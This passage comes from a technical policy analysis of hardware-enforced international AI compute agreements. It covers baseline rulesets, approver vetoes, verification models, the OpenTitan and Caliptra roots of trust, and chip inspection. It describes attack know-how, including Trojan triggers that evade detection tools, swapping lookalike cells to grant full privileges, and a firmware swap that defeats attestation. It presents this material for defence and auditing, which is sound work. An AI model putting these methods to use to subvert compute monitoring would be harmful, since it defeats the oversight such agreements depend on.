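Expiry would do less damage if a device fell back on a limited set of permitted uses instead of locking. Petrie and colleagues call this set a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, as long as the cluster's outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger one. It might also allow workloads that the authorities had previously signed as safe, such as running a certain AI model with its safeguards in place.

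With a generous baseline, the approvers might not need extensions, because most everyday uses of AI would keep running during a deadlock. States might also accept majority voting more readily, since an outvoted state could refuse the new rules and fall back on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept this arrangement if it shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

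However, nobody can reliably repair a faulty baseline. The baseline protects owners only if the approvers cannot take it away, so the device must keep accepting the original version whatever they sign later. If approvers could replace a faulty baseline with a better one, they could also remove it entirely. Suppose the test for a small cluster has a bug that lets 10,000 connected chips pass as hundreds of separate clusters. The approvers can publish a fix and honest owners will install it, but an owner who wants to exploit the bug can decline the fix, let the ordinary firmware expire, and run the faulty baseline for as long as the chips last.

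3mdeb's *Dasharo TrustRoot Ephemeral Key Incident* (2025) describes a computer whose one-time fuses held the fingerprint of a temporary signing key instead of the production key. Software cannot rewrite those fuses, so the only way to make the machine accept updates again was to replace its motherboard. The same mistake in a fleet of sealed AI chips would mean replacing the chips.

The baseline is also hard to set. If it allows too much, the approvers lose most of their control, and if it allows too little, it hardly protects anyone. Permanent approval for a particular AI model is risky too, because people may discover the model's dangers long after its release.

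A one-way ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, has some of the same problems. It needs no special mechanism if updates are voluntary, because owners will install only the ones that give them more freedom. They need not fear that a later update will introduce surveillance, but they can also refuse security fixes. Because nobody can tighten the rules later, the initial rules have to be very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a ban on all large computations after a major AI accident, followed by exceptions for those known to be safe. Even then, better algorithms could eventually make computations below the original limit dangerous.

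More general limits on future rules are hard to define. States would like a guarantee that no later rule will single one of them out. A device can check whether a number has gone up or down, but nobody knows how to write a test for whether a rule is fair to China. Any limit precise enough to enforce also has to be unchangeable, so the states give up some of the flexibility they wanted from flexHEG.

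### When the state that finds a flaw can block the repair

The hardest objection to the scheme is that a state could escape the rules and then use its veto to keep everyone else under them. Aarne and Petrie raise this objection themselves, and worry about a flaw in the software or firmware that would let a state quickly unlock a very large number of devices without breaking into each enclosure.

Suppose C finds such a flaw in version 7 and secretly uses it to exceed the cap while A and B comply. When A and B find out, they write a version 8 that fixes the flaw, but C refuses to sign it. A and B can either extend version 7, which keeps their own chips running under the cap, or let it expire, which locks their chips while C's keep running. If extensions needed all three signatures, C could lock A's and B's chips by refusing to sign. The two-of-three rule prevents this, but C can still exceed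 the cap while A and B obey it.

Even a signature from C might not help much, because C does not want to install the patch on its own chips. Expiry would put pressure on C if the flaw left the device's clock and start-up checks intact, but a flaw that gave C full control of the device would defeat those too. A and B most need firmware that lifts the cap on their own chips, but C can veto it because it changes the rules.

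The scheme could let any two approvers pass a security patch, but a device cannot distinguish a patch from a new restriction when both arrive as code. A and B could label an update as a patch and use it to slow down C's chips, which unanimity was supposed to prevent. The lower threshold is safer for changes to a single number within a fixed range, but few security holes can be fixed that way.

Another option is to let any two approvers release their own chips in an emergency. This would deal with C's attack, but A and B could also use it to leave the agreement whenever they liked. Without this rule, they could look for the same flaw, build chips without guarantee processors, or retaliate by economic or military means. The first two take time, during which C would extend its lead.

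Aarne and Petrie conclude that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make automatically enforced agreements unacceptable to many key states. That seems right, at least until designers can show that a quick, large-scale software attack is very unlikely. A device that can evaluate AI workloads will contain a lot of code, and firmware with valid signatures has had serious flaws before.

### Reporting without enforcing

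States could instead use the same hardware only for verification, with nothing on the chips to stop a state from breaking the limits. They would still need to agree on firmware, because a bad update could make the reports false, but no state could use its veto to keep a rival's chips locked.

Aarne and Petrie think this kind of agreement would probably be more stable than one enforced automatically. If A catches C cheating, A can abandon the limits the same day, so C gains only a small lead. Under automatic enforcement, A would first have to find a way to unlock its own chips.

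Aarne and Petrie also see advantages in enforcement. It stops even a powerful state from leaving the agreement suddenly, although a state that makes its own chips could leave gradually by producing ones without guarantee processors. A country that is strong militarily but falling behind in AI might be less tempted to use its strength while it still can if it had a lasting say in the rules. A verification agreement, by contrast, could collapse very quickly, because every member would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race. Enforcement would also be better if a few hours of cheating could bring decisive victory, though in 2025 they did not find that plausible.

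To compare the two, they use a simple game between two rivals. Each can keep to the agreement or break it first and start a race. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. *U*(*W*) is the value of winning, *P*(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *P*(*W*|*D*) is the chance that the first to defect goes on to win. Cooperation is stable if the expected value of defecting is less than 1:

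*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W*|*D*) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest states might value winning at 1.5 and put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. The left side is then 1.5 × 0.9 × *P*(*W*|*D*), which stays below 1 if the first defector's chance of winning is under 0.74. A state would therefore need odds of about three to one in its favour for cheating to be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie think hardware-based verification could plausibly detect the cheating before the state gained such a lead.

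The 10% is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% or more. The 1.5 is a guess, and the threshold depends heavily on it. If winning is worth 2 instead, the threshold drops from 0.74 to 0.56.

Aarne and Petrie also say that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chances if *P*(doom) is greater than 1/*U*(*W*). Their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*(*W*) instead. The two thresholds are far apart when the value of winning is large. If winning is worth 10, a catastrophe risk just above 10% would make cheating pointless by their stated threshold, but the correct figure is 90%.

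They admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. That preference makes cheating more attractive, because losing the race is less bad. If a state values defeat at 0.5, half as much as continued cooperation, the threshold falls to 0.61. For a state that is already ahead, joining is also a harder decision than staying. With an 80% chance of winning and a prize worth 1.5, it would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions.

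The model also treats the defector's chance of winning as fixed. The economist Li Gan challenges this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of a mutual pause in AI research between a leader and a rival six months behind. Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The rival would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 if it started after two. The leader therefore has less time to detect the programme as the pause goes on, and needs more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. If the rival has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up even at the beginning, and the agreement never works unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

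These dates depend on assumed values and are not forecasts, but they support Aarne and Petrie's point about the speed of the response. If the leader needs one month to restart its research after catching the rival, the agreement lasts 14.8 months instead of 18.9, and if it needs two months, the agreement lasts 10.9. Any time the leader spent unlocking its own chips would shorten the agreement in the same way.

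Gan's results are also less favourable to verification when a race is very dangerous. Aarne and Petrie assume that the honest side will always respond to cheating by racing, so in their model a more dangerous race always makes the agreement more stable. In Gan's more dangerous scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a completed three-year pause. The leader would rather let its rival cheat than join the race. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement then works for only about four months.

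Verification relies on that threat, unlike automatic enforcement. The case for leaving enforcement out is therefore strongest when a race would be dangerous but survivable. If both sides believed that a race would probably kill everyone, detecting a violation might change nothing, and they would have more reason to want chips that automatically blocked their use in one.

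## OpenTitan and Caliptra: what an open-source security chip lets outsiders check

Aarne and Petrie suggested two open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as starting points for a guarantee processor. Both are roots of trust, so they can check a device's firmware but not what an AI chip is computing. Anyone can download the source code, including a government that distrusts the companies behind it. Outsiders have examined both designs for several years, so it is fairly clear what such a government could learn from the code and what it would still have to accept without checking.

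### OpenTitan and its two key-holders

Google and its partners have developed OpenTitan in public since 2019. lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, England, runs the project's governing board and technical committee and is responsible for the quality of the code, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan*. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton manufactures the first chip, a version of the design called Earl Grey. In March, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks on sale contained it and that Google expected to install it in its data centres later that year. Rivos, another chip company, has announced that its server processors will use Darjeeling, a version that fits inside a larger chip. Neither company sells these chips on the open market, so an outsider can't order a sample, but a foreign laboratory could buy a Chromebook and take the chip out.

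When an Earl Grey chip powers on, it runs a small program in read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. This program's main job is to check the next one, ROM_EXT. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, it computes a hash of ROM_EXT and checks the signature against public keys stored on the chip by the "Silicon Creator", the party that set up the chip at the factory. If the signature is valid, ROM_EXT starts and checks the bootloader in the same way, but against the keys of the "Silicon Owner", whoever controls the device at the time. The bootloader then starts the rest of the owner's software. If a check fails and there is no valid spare copy, the chip does not start.

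The owner can change during the chip's life, but the creator cannot. To sell a device, the owner gives up ownership, and ROM_EXT then activates the buyer's keys. The buyer doesn't have to trust any previous owner, but does have to trust the creator, who can sign a new ROM_EXT at any time. ROM_EXT controls whose bootloader the chip will accept, so a dishonest creator could sign a version that lets the chip run somebody else's code.

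The creator can also make a signature valid only on particular devices by including their identity numbers in the signed data. This is useful for testing an update on a few machines. Between rival states, it would also be a convenient way to exempt one side's chips, and the exemption would appear in a signed file rather than in the published design.

Each chip has four slots for each type of creator key. If a key is stolen, the factory can mark it as revoked in every chip it makes after the theft is discovered, but OpenTitan's documentation acknowledges that this does not protect chips made earlier.

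Google presents ownership transfer as a way to avoid "co-signing", so that each owner controls its own update schedule. That suits a company running its own servers, but flexHEG needs several approvers to sign every update. OpenTitan's current design calls for two signatures on ROM_EXT, based on different kinds of mathematics, but the creator makes both. To adapt OpenTitan for a treaty, designers would have to split the creator's keys among the approvers or write new read-only code that counts signatures from several parties.

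### Caliptra, a root of trust inside a larger chip

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a chipmaker builds into its own processor, accelerator or storage controller. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established it in 2022. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, publishes the main versions of the specification, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, hosts the code. Anyone may use the design or propose changes, but the four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance's slides, *Caliptra* (2025). All four are American, so a Chinese company could report a flaw but would have no vote on a disputed repair.

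Caliptra's basic job is to collect the evidence for attestation. As each piece of firmware loads, the chip sends Caliptra a "measurement" (a hash of the code or its settings), which Caliptra stores and signs.

In the original version, another part of the chip loaded Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra checked the firmware's signature but could not measure the part that delivered it. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this other part was therefore the real root of the measurements. Version 2 offers a larger subsystem that includes a microcontroller, whose firmware Caliptra loads, and functions for updating and recovering firmware. It also adds signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Version 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced that October, adds key management for self-encrypting drives. Chipmakers can still choose the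 older arrangement, so a verifier who knows only that a chip contains Caliptra cannot tell which arrangement it uses.

Caliptra is closer than OpenTitan to what a treaty would need, because its firmware package has places for signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner. The manufacturer can vouch that the code is genuine, and the owner can keep out updates it has not approved. Both sign a short header that contains a hash of the table of contents, which contains a hash of each piece of firmware, so altering any piece causes a hash mismatch. Caliptra also has rollback protection, but CHIPS Alliance documents a fuse that turns it off. An inspector can learn from the public code that the fuse exists, but has to check each chip to find out how the manufacturer set it.

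It is harder to say which AI chips contain Caliptra. The specification covers data-centre accelerators, but neither CHIPS Alliance's 2025 announcement nor the summit programme from CHIPS Alliance (2026) names one that contains it. Nvidia is a founder, but that doesn't mean its H100 contains Caliptra. Slides from Microsoft (2025) include Caliptra in the hardware security of its Azure cloud service. Axiado, which makes control chips for servers, says it has integrated Caliptra and demonstrated it on platforms with AMD's server processors. A buyer could ask the manufacturer for its trademark audit, which a company must complete before it can claim to use Caliptra, according to Keysight's *Caliptra™️Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*.

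### What the public files leave out

Both projects publish their RTL, the source code that software uses to generate the circuits. A finished chip also needs parts from the foundry or the chipmaker.

| Part | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | Public | Public |
| Firmware | Public start-up code; some vendor software is closed | Public reference firmware; chipmakers add their own for the rest of the chip |
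| Tests | Public, including a catalogue of physical attacks | Public, with coverage reports |
| Analogue circuits, such as the source of random numbers | Closed | Left to the chipmaker |
| Foundry parts, such as memories | Closed | Left to the chipmaker |
| Physical layout | Left to the manufacturer | Left to the chipmaker |
| Private signing keys | Held by creator and owner | Held by manufacturer and owner |

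CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, lists what is out of scope: foundry components, physical countermeasures, analogue components, testing and set-up after manufacture, and certification. Flaws in some of these could defeat the chip's security even if the public code is correct. In version 2.1, a chip's secret identity begins as 512 bits from a random number generator, which relies on an analogue source of noise. A chipmaker that rigged the generator to produce only a trillion different values could try them all, work out a chip's keys and forge its attestations. Caliptra tests the noise source and by default rejects it if the same bit repeats 41 times in a row, but a rigged sequence that looked random would pass.

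Even the circuits will not exactly match the public code, because the chipmaker adds a secret value, called a "class RTL key" in the specification, to conceal the seed stored in each chip. An inspector who compared a chip with the published design would find this difference and have to decide whether to accept it.

The specification also doesn't cover an attacker who opens the chip's package, though it does cover one who tampers with the chip's voltage or measures its radio emissions. That is reasonable for a cloud company protecting its own servers. Under a treaty, the owner may be the attacker, so Caliptra would need a secure enclosure like flexHEG's.

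Reviewers also need the exact version of the design that the factory used to make the chip. OpenTitan's public repository has changed more than 29,200 times. Its current documentation describes a type of quantum-resistant signature called ML-DSA, but Google says that the chip in Chromebooks uses a different type, SLH-DSA, and that ML-DSA will come with the second generation. An auditor who read only the latest files would check a start-up process that the shipped chip does not use. Caliptra's maintainers label each release and publish its code and test results together, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

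Caliptra is at least small enough to review. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), reports 1,640,145 logic gates for the whole subsystem, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. At four transistors per gate, that is roughly 6.6 million transistors, excluding memories, which is less than one ten-thousandth of the number in an H100. Caliptra still has more than 300,000 lines of RTL, plus the firmware.

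### What outside reviewers found

In August and September 2023, Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review Caliptra. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the read-only code and firmware. They consulted the RTL when necessary, but it was outside the review's scope. Kisliakov and colleagues reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 for information only. By 13 October the developers had fixed 25 of them and accepted the risk of the remaining one, which was minor.

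One of the high-risk flaws would have let an attacker run unsigned firmware. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, and the lock meant to keep them apart was incomplete. A malicious component could interfere at the right moment, making Caliptra check a clean copy of the firmware and then load a different one.

The consultants praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. But the firmware contained hundreds of blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks. The consultants didn't have time to read them all, so they concentrated on the ones an attacker could reach. They found serious mistakes in thirty person-days, but would have needed far more time to rule out a well-hidden backdoor.

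The review followed SAFE, the Open Compute Project's framework for security audits. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes three levels of review. The first looks for flaws in a component, the second adds the interactions between components, and the third adds physical attacks. The audit gives no pass or fail result. The product's maker receives a detailed report and decides whether the auditor may publish a short version. The auditor can refuse to issue the short version if the maker has withheld too much information. Microsoft reports that AMD was among the first companies to try a published summary, for its MI300X AI accelerators. A rival government could use these summaries, but it would want to choose the auditor and see the full report. CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides state that SAFE audits have since covered Caliptra's RTL as well as its firmware.

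Bryankel adds that outside firms formally verify Caliptra. To do this, engineers write down a property of the circuit, such as that software can never read the device's secret key, and use a program to try to prove that it holds for every possible sequence of inputs. A proof is much stronger evidence than a test, but it covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down.

For OpenTitan, Google instead reports that more than 40,000 tests run every night and cover over 90% of the code and the planned functions. These tests are good at catching accidental flaws but would probably miss one planted deliberately and triggered by a secret value. If each test tried a million random values, hitting one secret 64-bit number would take more than a million years on average. A reviewer could do better by reading the lines that the tests never run, since the code behind such a trigger might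 well be among them.

The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC ran physical tests on early and production versions of the OpenTitan chip. It opened chips with acid and precision milling, fired lasers at the circuits to cause errors, and measured signals that might leak keys. lowRISC supplied special firmware for the tests. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* does not give the hours spent or list any flaws, and a separate announcement, Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, mentions only "several hardening measures". The most useful result for outsiders is the public test catalogue, because another government's laboratory could use it to repeat the attacks on chips it chose itself.

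A flaw that came to light in Caliptra in August 2026 looks a lot like the one from 2023. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 of the read-only code. During a firmware update, Caliptra is meant to check the new firmware in a designated temporary memory area and load it from there, but the code did not confirm that the firmware was in that area. An attacker who already controlled the accompanying microcontroller could therefore supply an address in unprotected memory, wait for the check to pass, and swap the firmware before Caliptra loaded it. Caliptra would then run the altered firmware while its attestation still reported the hash of the original.

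The project rated the flaw 5.6 out of 10, or "medium", and an attack requires control of the microcontroller. But a state that helped make the chip or its firmware might have that control. The rating looks too low for a treaty, because the chip could break the rules while still reporting compliance. Updates can't rewrite read-only code in finished chips, so anyone with an affected chip has to block the attack another way, such as by protecting the memory involved.

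Two other flaws from 2026 were less serious. OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) describes an encryption function that, in some cases, left the first part of a message out of its check for tampering. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes a debug-unlock token that could work on a chip other than the intended one. An attacker would need access to the chipmaker's signing service to exploit this second flaw.

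### Reviewing designs with AI

AI could make it much cheaper for each side to do its own review. Caspia (2026), a Florida company that sells software for checking chip designs, announced in May that an analysis of Caliptra's RTL had produced 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority findings. New AI features in its tool identify what needs protecting in a design and rank the warnings. Caspia says these features can cut weeks or months of work to minutes or hours.

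Caspia gave details of only one type of finding, which concerns the codes a circuit uses for its internal states. If "locked" is 00 and "unlocked" is 01, a laser or voltage jolt that flips one bit could unlock the device. Kisliakov and colleagues had already recommended codes that differ in several bits, so this kind of weakness was not new to the project. Caspia calls its findings vulnerabilities, but a warning from such a tool does not show that an attack would work.

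In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine one module of an open-source AI accelerator that Nvidia designed. The module receives configuration commands and forwards them to other parts of the accelerator. The models listed what needed protecting, described a possible attack and wrote the tests. In simulation, 30 of 31 commands reached their destinations without any check on who had sent them, and the other went to an unused address.

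The module accepts every command by design, so all the tests demonstrated the same weakness, and the figure of 30 out of 31 is not a detection rate. That weakness matters only if the surrounding chip fails to filter commands first. Hasan and colleagues did show that AI can go from reading a module to running relevant tests on it, but they did not try it on a deliberately concealed hardware Trojan. Open designs make that experiment easy to set up, since a government could plant Trojans in copies of Caliptra's RTL and count how many each tool finds.

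### Does publishing the design help attackers?

Most chipmakers still keep their designs secret, and a public design saves an attacker work. Kisliakov and colleagues, for example, published the machine instructions around one weak safety check and noted that its two readings were a fixed number of clock cycles apart, which an attacker needs to know to time a voltage jolt. The developers had fixed the problem by then, but anyone can extract similar information from the public code. Attackers can also use warnings about flaws in read-only code to learn which finished chips to look for.

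The usual reply comes from the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. His argument is stronger between states. A national laboratory can open a chip and study its circuits, and the state whose companies designed it may already have the design files, so secrecy would mainly keep the design from the government that needs reassurance.

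A company can have a secret design audited under a confidentiality agreement, but publication lets a distrustful government choose its own auditors and confirm that a repair works. Publication does not guarantee that reviewers will find every flaw. Caliptra's August flaw was in released versions of the code, despite the public RTL, the earlier audit and a very similar bug in 2023.

CHIPS Alliance wants manufacturers to use Caliptra's code without modification. This concentrates review on one design, but any flaw reviewers miss can affect products from several companies. Under a treaty, a state that found such a flaw first could keep it secret and exploit it, and AI tools would make the search easier for that state as well as for honest reviewers. Publishing the design still seems better for rivals, since neither could sensibly rely on a design it was not allowed to read. But they would have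 to pay people to keep looking for flaws, reward them for reporting what they found, and assume that the other side might know of a flaw it had not reported.

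## Checking that a manufactured chip matches its design

Published source code shows what a chip should contain, but the factory could make something else. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) considers how outsiders, including rival governments, could check for threats from design through manufacturing. It concludes that no existing countermeasure gives enough protection by itself and proposes combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. Experiments on real chips give a fairly good idea of what the individual checks can catch.

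### From source code to a delivered chip

Design software turns the RTL into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. It builds the gates from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits from a library tied to the foundry's process. It then produces a layout, a file with the exact shapes on every layer of the chip. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils for projecting those shapes onto silicon wafers. The processed wafers are cut into separate chips, or dies, which a packaging company encloses and tests. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* notes that the owner of a design may hire an outside design house to produce the layout.

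| Step | Who could alter the chip | What the change would look like |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | Designers; suppliers of ready-made blocks | Extra code that does nothing until a rare event |
| Netlist and layout | Design house; makers of design software | Gates or wires with no counterpart in the RTL |
| Handover and masks | Anyone with access to the files | Extra cells in empty space, or one cell in place of another |
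| Fabrication | Foundry engineers | The same shapes with different electrical properties |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging company; test staff | A different or additional die under the correct label |
| Delivery | Shippers, resellers, the owner | A different chip in an identical package |

An attacker at one step may also have help at another. For example, a packaging company that swaps dies is much harder to catch if the test laboratory is colluding with it. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, examines this kind of cooperation.

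### Trojans that are already in the design

Chip designers buy many of their blocks from other companies. Behnam (2018), in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, argues that attackers tend to prefer tampering with these blocks because they don't need access to a foundry. A typical hardware Trojan has a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. In a guarantee processor, the trigger might be a certain number in an incoming file, and the payload might halve the count of training operations.

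Ordinary tests rarely activate a Trojan's trigger, so researchers have built tools that look for suspiciously idle circuitry. UCI, which Behnam describes, flags logic that had no effect during testing. Another tool, FANCI, estimates how strongly each wire influences the results and flags the weakest. A circuit that compares its input with a secret 64-bit number stands out to FANCI because each input wire affects the result for only a tiny share of the possible inputs. But an attacker can spread the comparison over several clock cycles, for example by checking four bits at a time over 16 cycles, so that each step looks like ordinary logic. Researchers demonstrated this kind of evasion with a Trojan design called DeTrust. An inspector can make FANCI stricter, but it will then flag many harmless gates.

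Reading the source code is still the best defence, if the supplier allows it. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an open-hardware designer, wrote on his blog, bunnie studios, about advising Cramium, a start-up that planned to publish the RTL for its chip's main security circuits. But the block connecting those circuits would come from Arm, a large supplier of processor designs, and would stay closed. Huang called this the biggest red flag in the plan. Cramium wanted a proven block because a single production attempt would cost more than $20 million.

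Even with fully open RTL, an inspector has to confirm that the netlist matches it. In equivalence checking, a program searches for an input that would make the two versions produce different outputs. If it proves that no such input exists, the two versions behave identically. Each government could run its own checker, so neither would have to trust the other's design software. The check only compares the netlist with the RTL, so it would not catch a Trojan in the original RTL.

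Working back from a finished chip to its source code is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists matching a scanned layout to its source code as an open research problem. The practical approach is to check the layout against the code, then check the chip against the layout.

### What a factory could change

The simplest way to tamper with a chip at the factory is to add cells. Layouts contain empty areas that the design software fills with inactive "filler" cells, and an attacker can put working logic there. A subtler change is to replace one working cell with another of the same width, such as one that outputs 0 where the original would output 1. One person with access to the layout file could do this, and other staff would then produce the altered chips without knowing it.

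Dopant-level Trojans don't change the shapes of a chip's circuits, so the wiring looks normal. Dopants are impurities that foundries add to silicon to control how it conducts, and changing them in a few transistors can leave those transistors permanently on or off. If the transistors belong to a random number generator, some of its "random" bits might never change. Schneier on Security's *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (2018) quotes the researchers who proposed this attack as saying that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. The evidence on detection therefore comes from Trojans that researchers made themselves.

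An attacker can also replace the real chip instead of altering it. Huang points out that this could happen at any step between the foundry and the finished product, and that standard packages make it particularly easy. The substitute would have to produce a signature that matches a registered device key. That is a serious obstacle if the chip gets its key at the foundry, but not if it gets the key after the swap.

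### Forty planted changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, is the main public test of chip inspection. It examined four chips that Thorben Moos had designed during his doctoral research. A foundry had made them using 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, where smaller numbers mean finer features. The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The other researchers then had to find the differences between each chip and its altered file without knowing where to look. Each chip differed from its file in ten places. Four were logic cells where the file showed filler, and six were cells of a different type from the one in the file.

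The cells are in the lowest layer of a chip, beneath all the wiring, so the team reached them from the back. They milled away most of the silicon, etched off the rest with a chemical, and took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope, which can show much smaller details than a light microscope. Software aligned the pictures with the layout, cropped out each cell, and compared it with others that had the same label.

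| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough to check by hand. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the smallest chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row, so a clean room would help.

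The three misses were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Puschner and colleagues hoped that a better microscope or software would find them. Their result also depends on having chosen the positions of the changes at random, since a real attacker would pick the cells that are hardest to tell apart. Because Puschner and colleagues assumed that the layout sent to the foundry was clean, the experiment covers only the later part of Ilhan and colleagues' threat model.

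### Cells that look the same

Better software did find the three missing cells. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same pictures and concentrated on vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots. They took 50 examples of each type of cell, lined them up, and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. This gave a clean pattern for each type. They then flagged any cell that fitted another type's pattern better than its own. The method found all 24 replaced cells, with 91 false alarms at 28 nanometres instead of 343. (At 65 nanometres it produced more than 5,000, because it mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias.)

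But a more serious problem is that some cells with different functions have identical or nearly identical via patterns. Dorschel and colleagues scored every pair of cells with the same width and different functions by the fraction of their vias that line up, so a pair with 12 of 16 aligned scores 0.75. At 28 nanometres, five pairs had identical patterns and scored 1. The 40- and 90-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. Most of these lookalikes are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

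To find out what an attacker could do with such cells, Dorschel and colleagues altered layouts of Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the core run every program with the highest privileges, so any program could read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The researchers did not manufacture the altered core, but they already had pictures of nearly all the cells it would contain, and the swapped cells would look like those in the original design.

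This Trojan is easy to find by other means. Because the privilege check always passes, a tester only has to run a program that attempts a forbidden operation. That test would miss a Trojan with a secret trigger, but building one would take many more exchanged cells and more skill. Getting past both the microscope and the electrical tests is therefore much harder than getting past either alone, which is good evidence for Ilhan and colleagues' layered approach.

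Sharper images would not help much in telling the lookalike cells apart, because even the contacts on the layer above are in the same places. It works better to leave these cells out of the design. Dorschel and colleagues set the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. The resulting chip was 0.013% larger, and the penalties in speed and power were also below 0.05%. An attacker can still insert one of the banned cells, but the design no longer contains an identical-looking cell for it to replace. Because the penalties are so small, any jointly designed guarantee processor should leave these cells out.

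Dopant-level changes remain a problem. Some electron-microscope techniques can make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good images of a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult. Inspectors might use these techniques only on small critical areas, such as the random number generator.

### Smaller features and bigger chips

Current accelerators use much finer processes than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalike cells will become more common as features shrink. They studied only one library at each of four sizes, so this is a guess. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nanometres, in which four teams with 23 designers in total tried to make layouts that left no room for Trojans. Three attackers kept finding ways to insert them, and even the best layouts still had some weaknesses.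 The contest shows that inserting Trojans is still possible at 7 nanometres, but it used only design files, so it didn't test whether a microscope would find them.

Size is an even bigger obstacle. The 28-nanometre test chip covered just under one square millimetre and took 36 hours to photograph. An H100 covers about 814 square millimetres. At the same rate, photographing one would take a single microscope about three and a half years, and its finer features would need more detailed images. Using several microscopes would be faster, but no inspector could do this for hundreds of chips.

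A root of trust is far easier to check. Caliptra, with 1.6 million gates, is similar in scale to the 28-nanometre test chip, so photographing one made in that process might take a few days. This supports flexHEG's idea of a small separate processor, if its designers are willing to use an older process. Huang notes that some foundries already let designers publish a chip's complete layout at 90 to 180 nanometres. Cramium chose 22 nanometres, where the foundry's confidentiality rules forbid this.

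Commercial buyers would probably make the same choice. In a discussion under his post, Huang imagined a $200 chip that outsiders could verify down to the transistors and a $5 chip that they could mostly verify, and he expected the cheaper one to win easily. The choice might be different under a treaty, because $200 is very little next to the price of an accelerator. Speed is a harder problem than price, because a chip made on an older process could hold the keys and check signatures but would struggle to encrypt everything that an AI chip sends.

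### Looking through the silicon

Delayering destroys the chip, so a chip inspected this way can't go into service. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an inspector can shine infrared into the back of a chip and photograph the circuits without damaging it, as long as nothing covers the back. Huang received a grant to work on this kind of optical inspection and published a paper on it in 2023.

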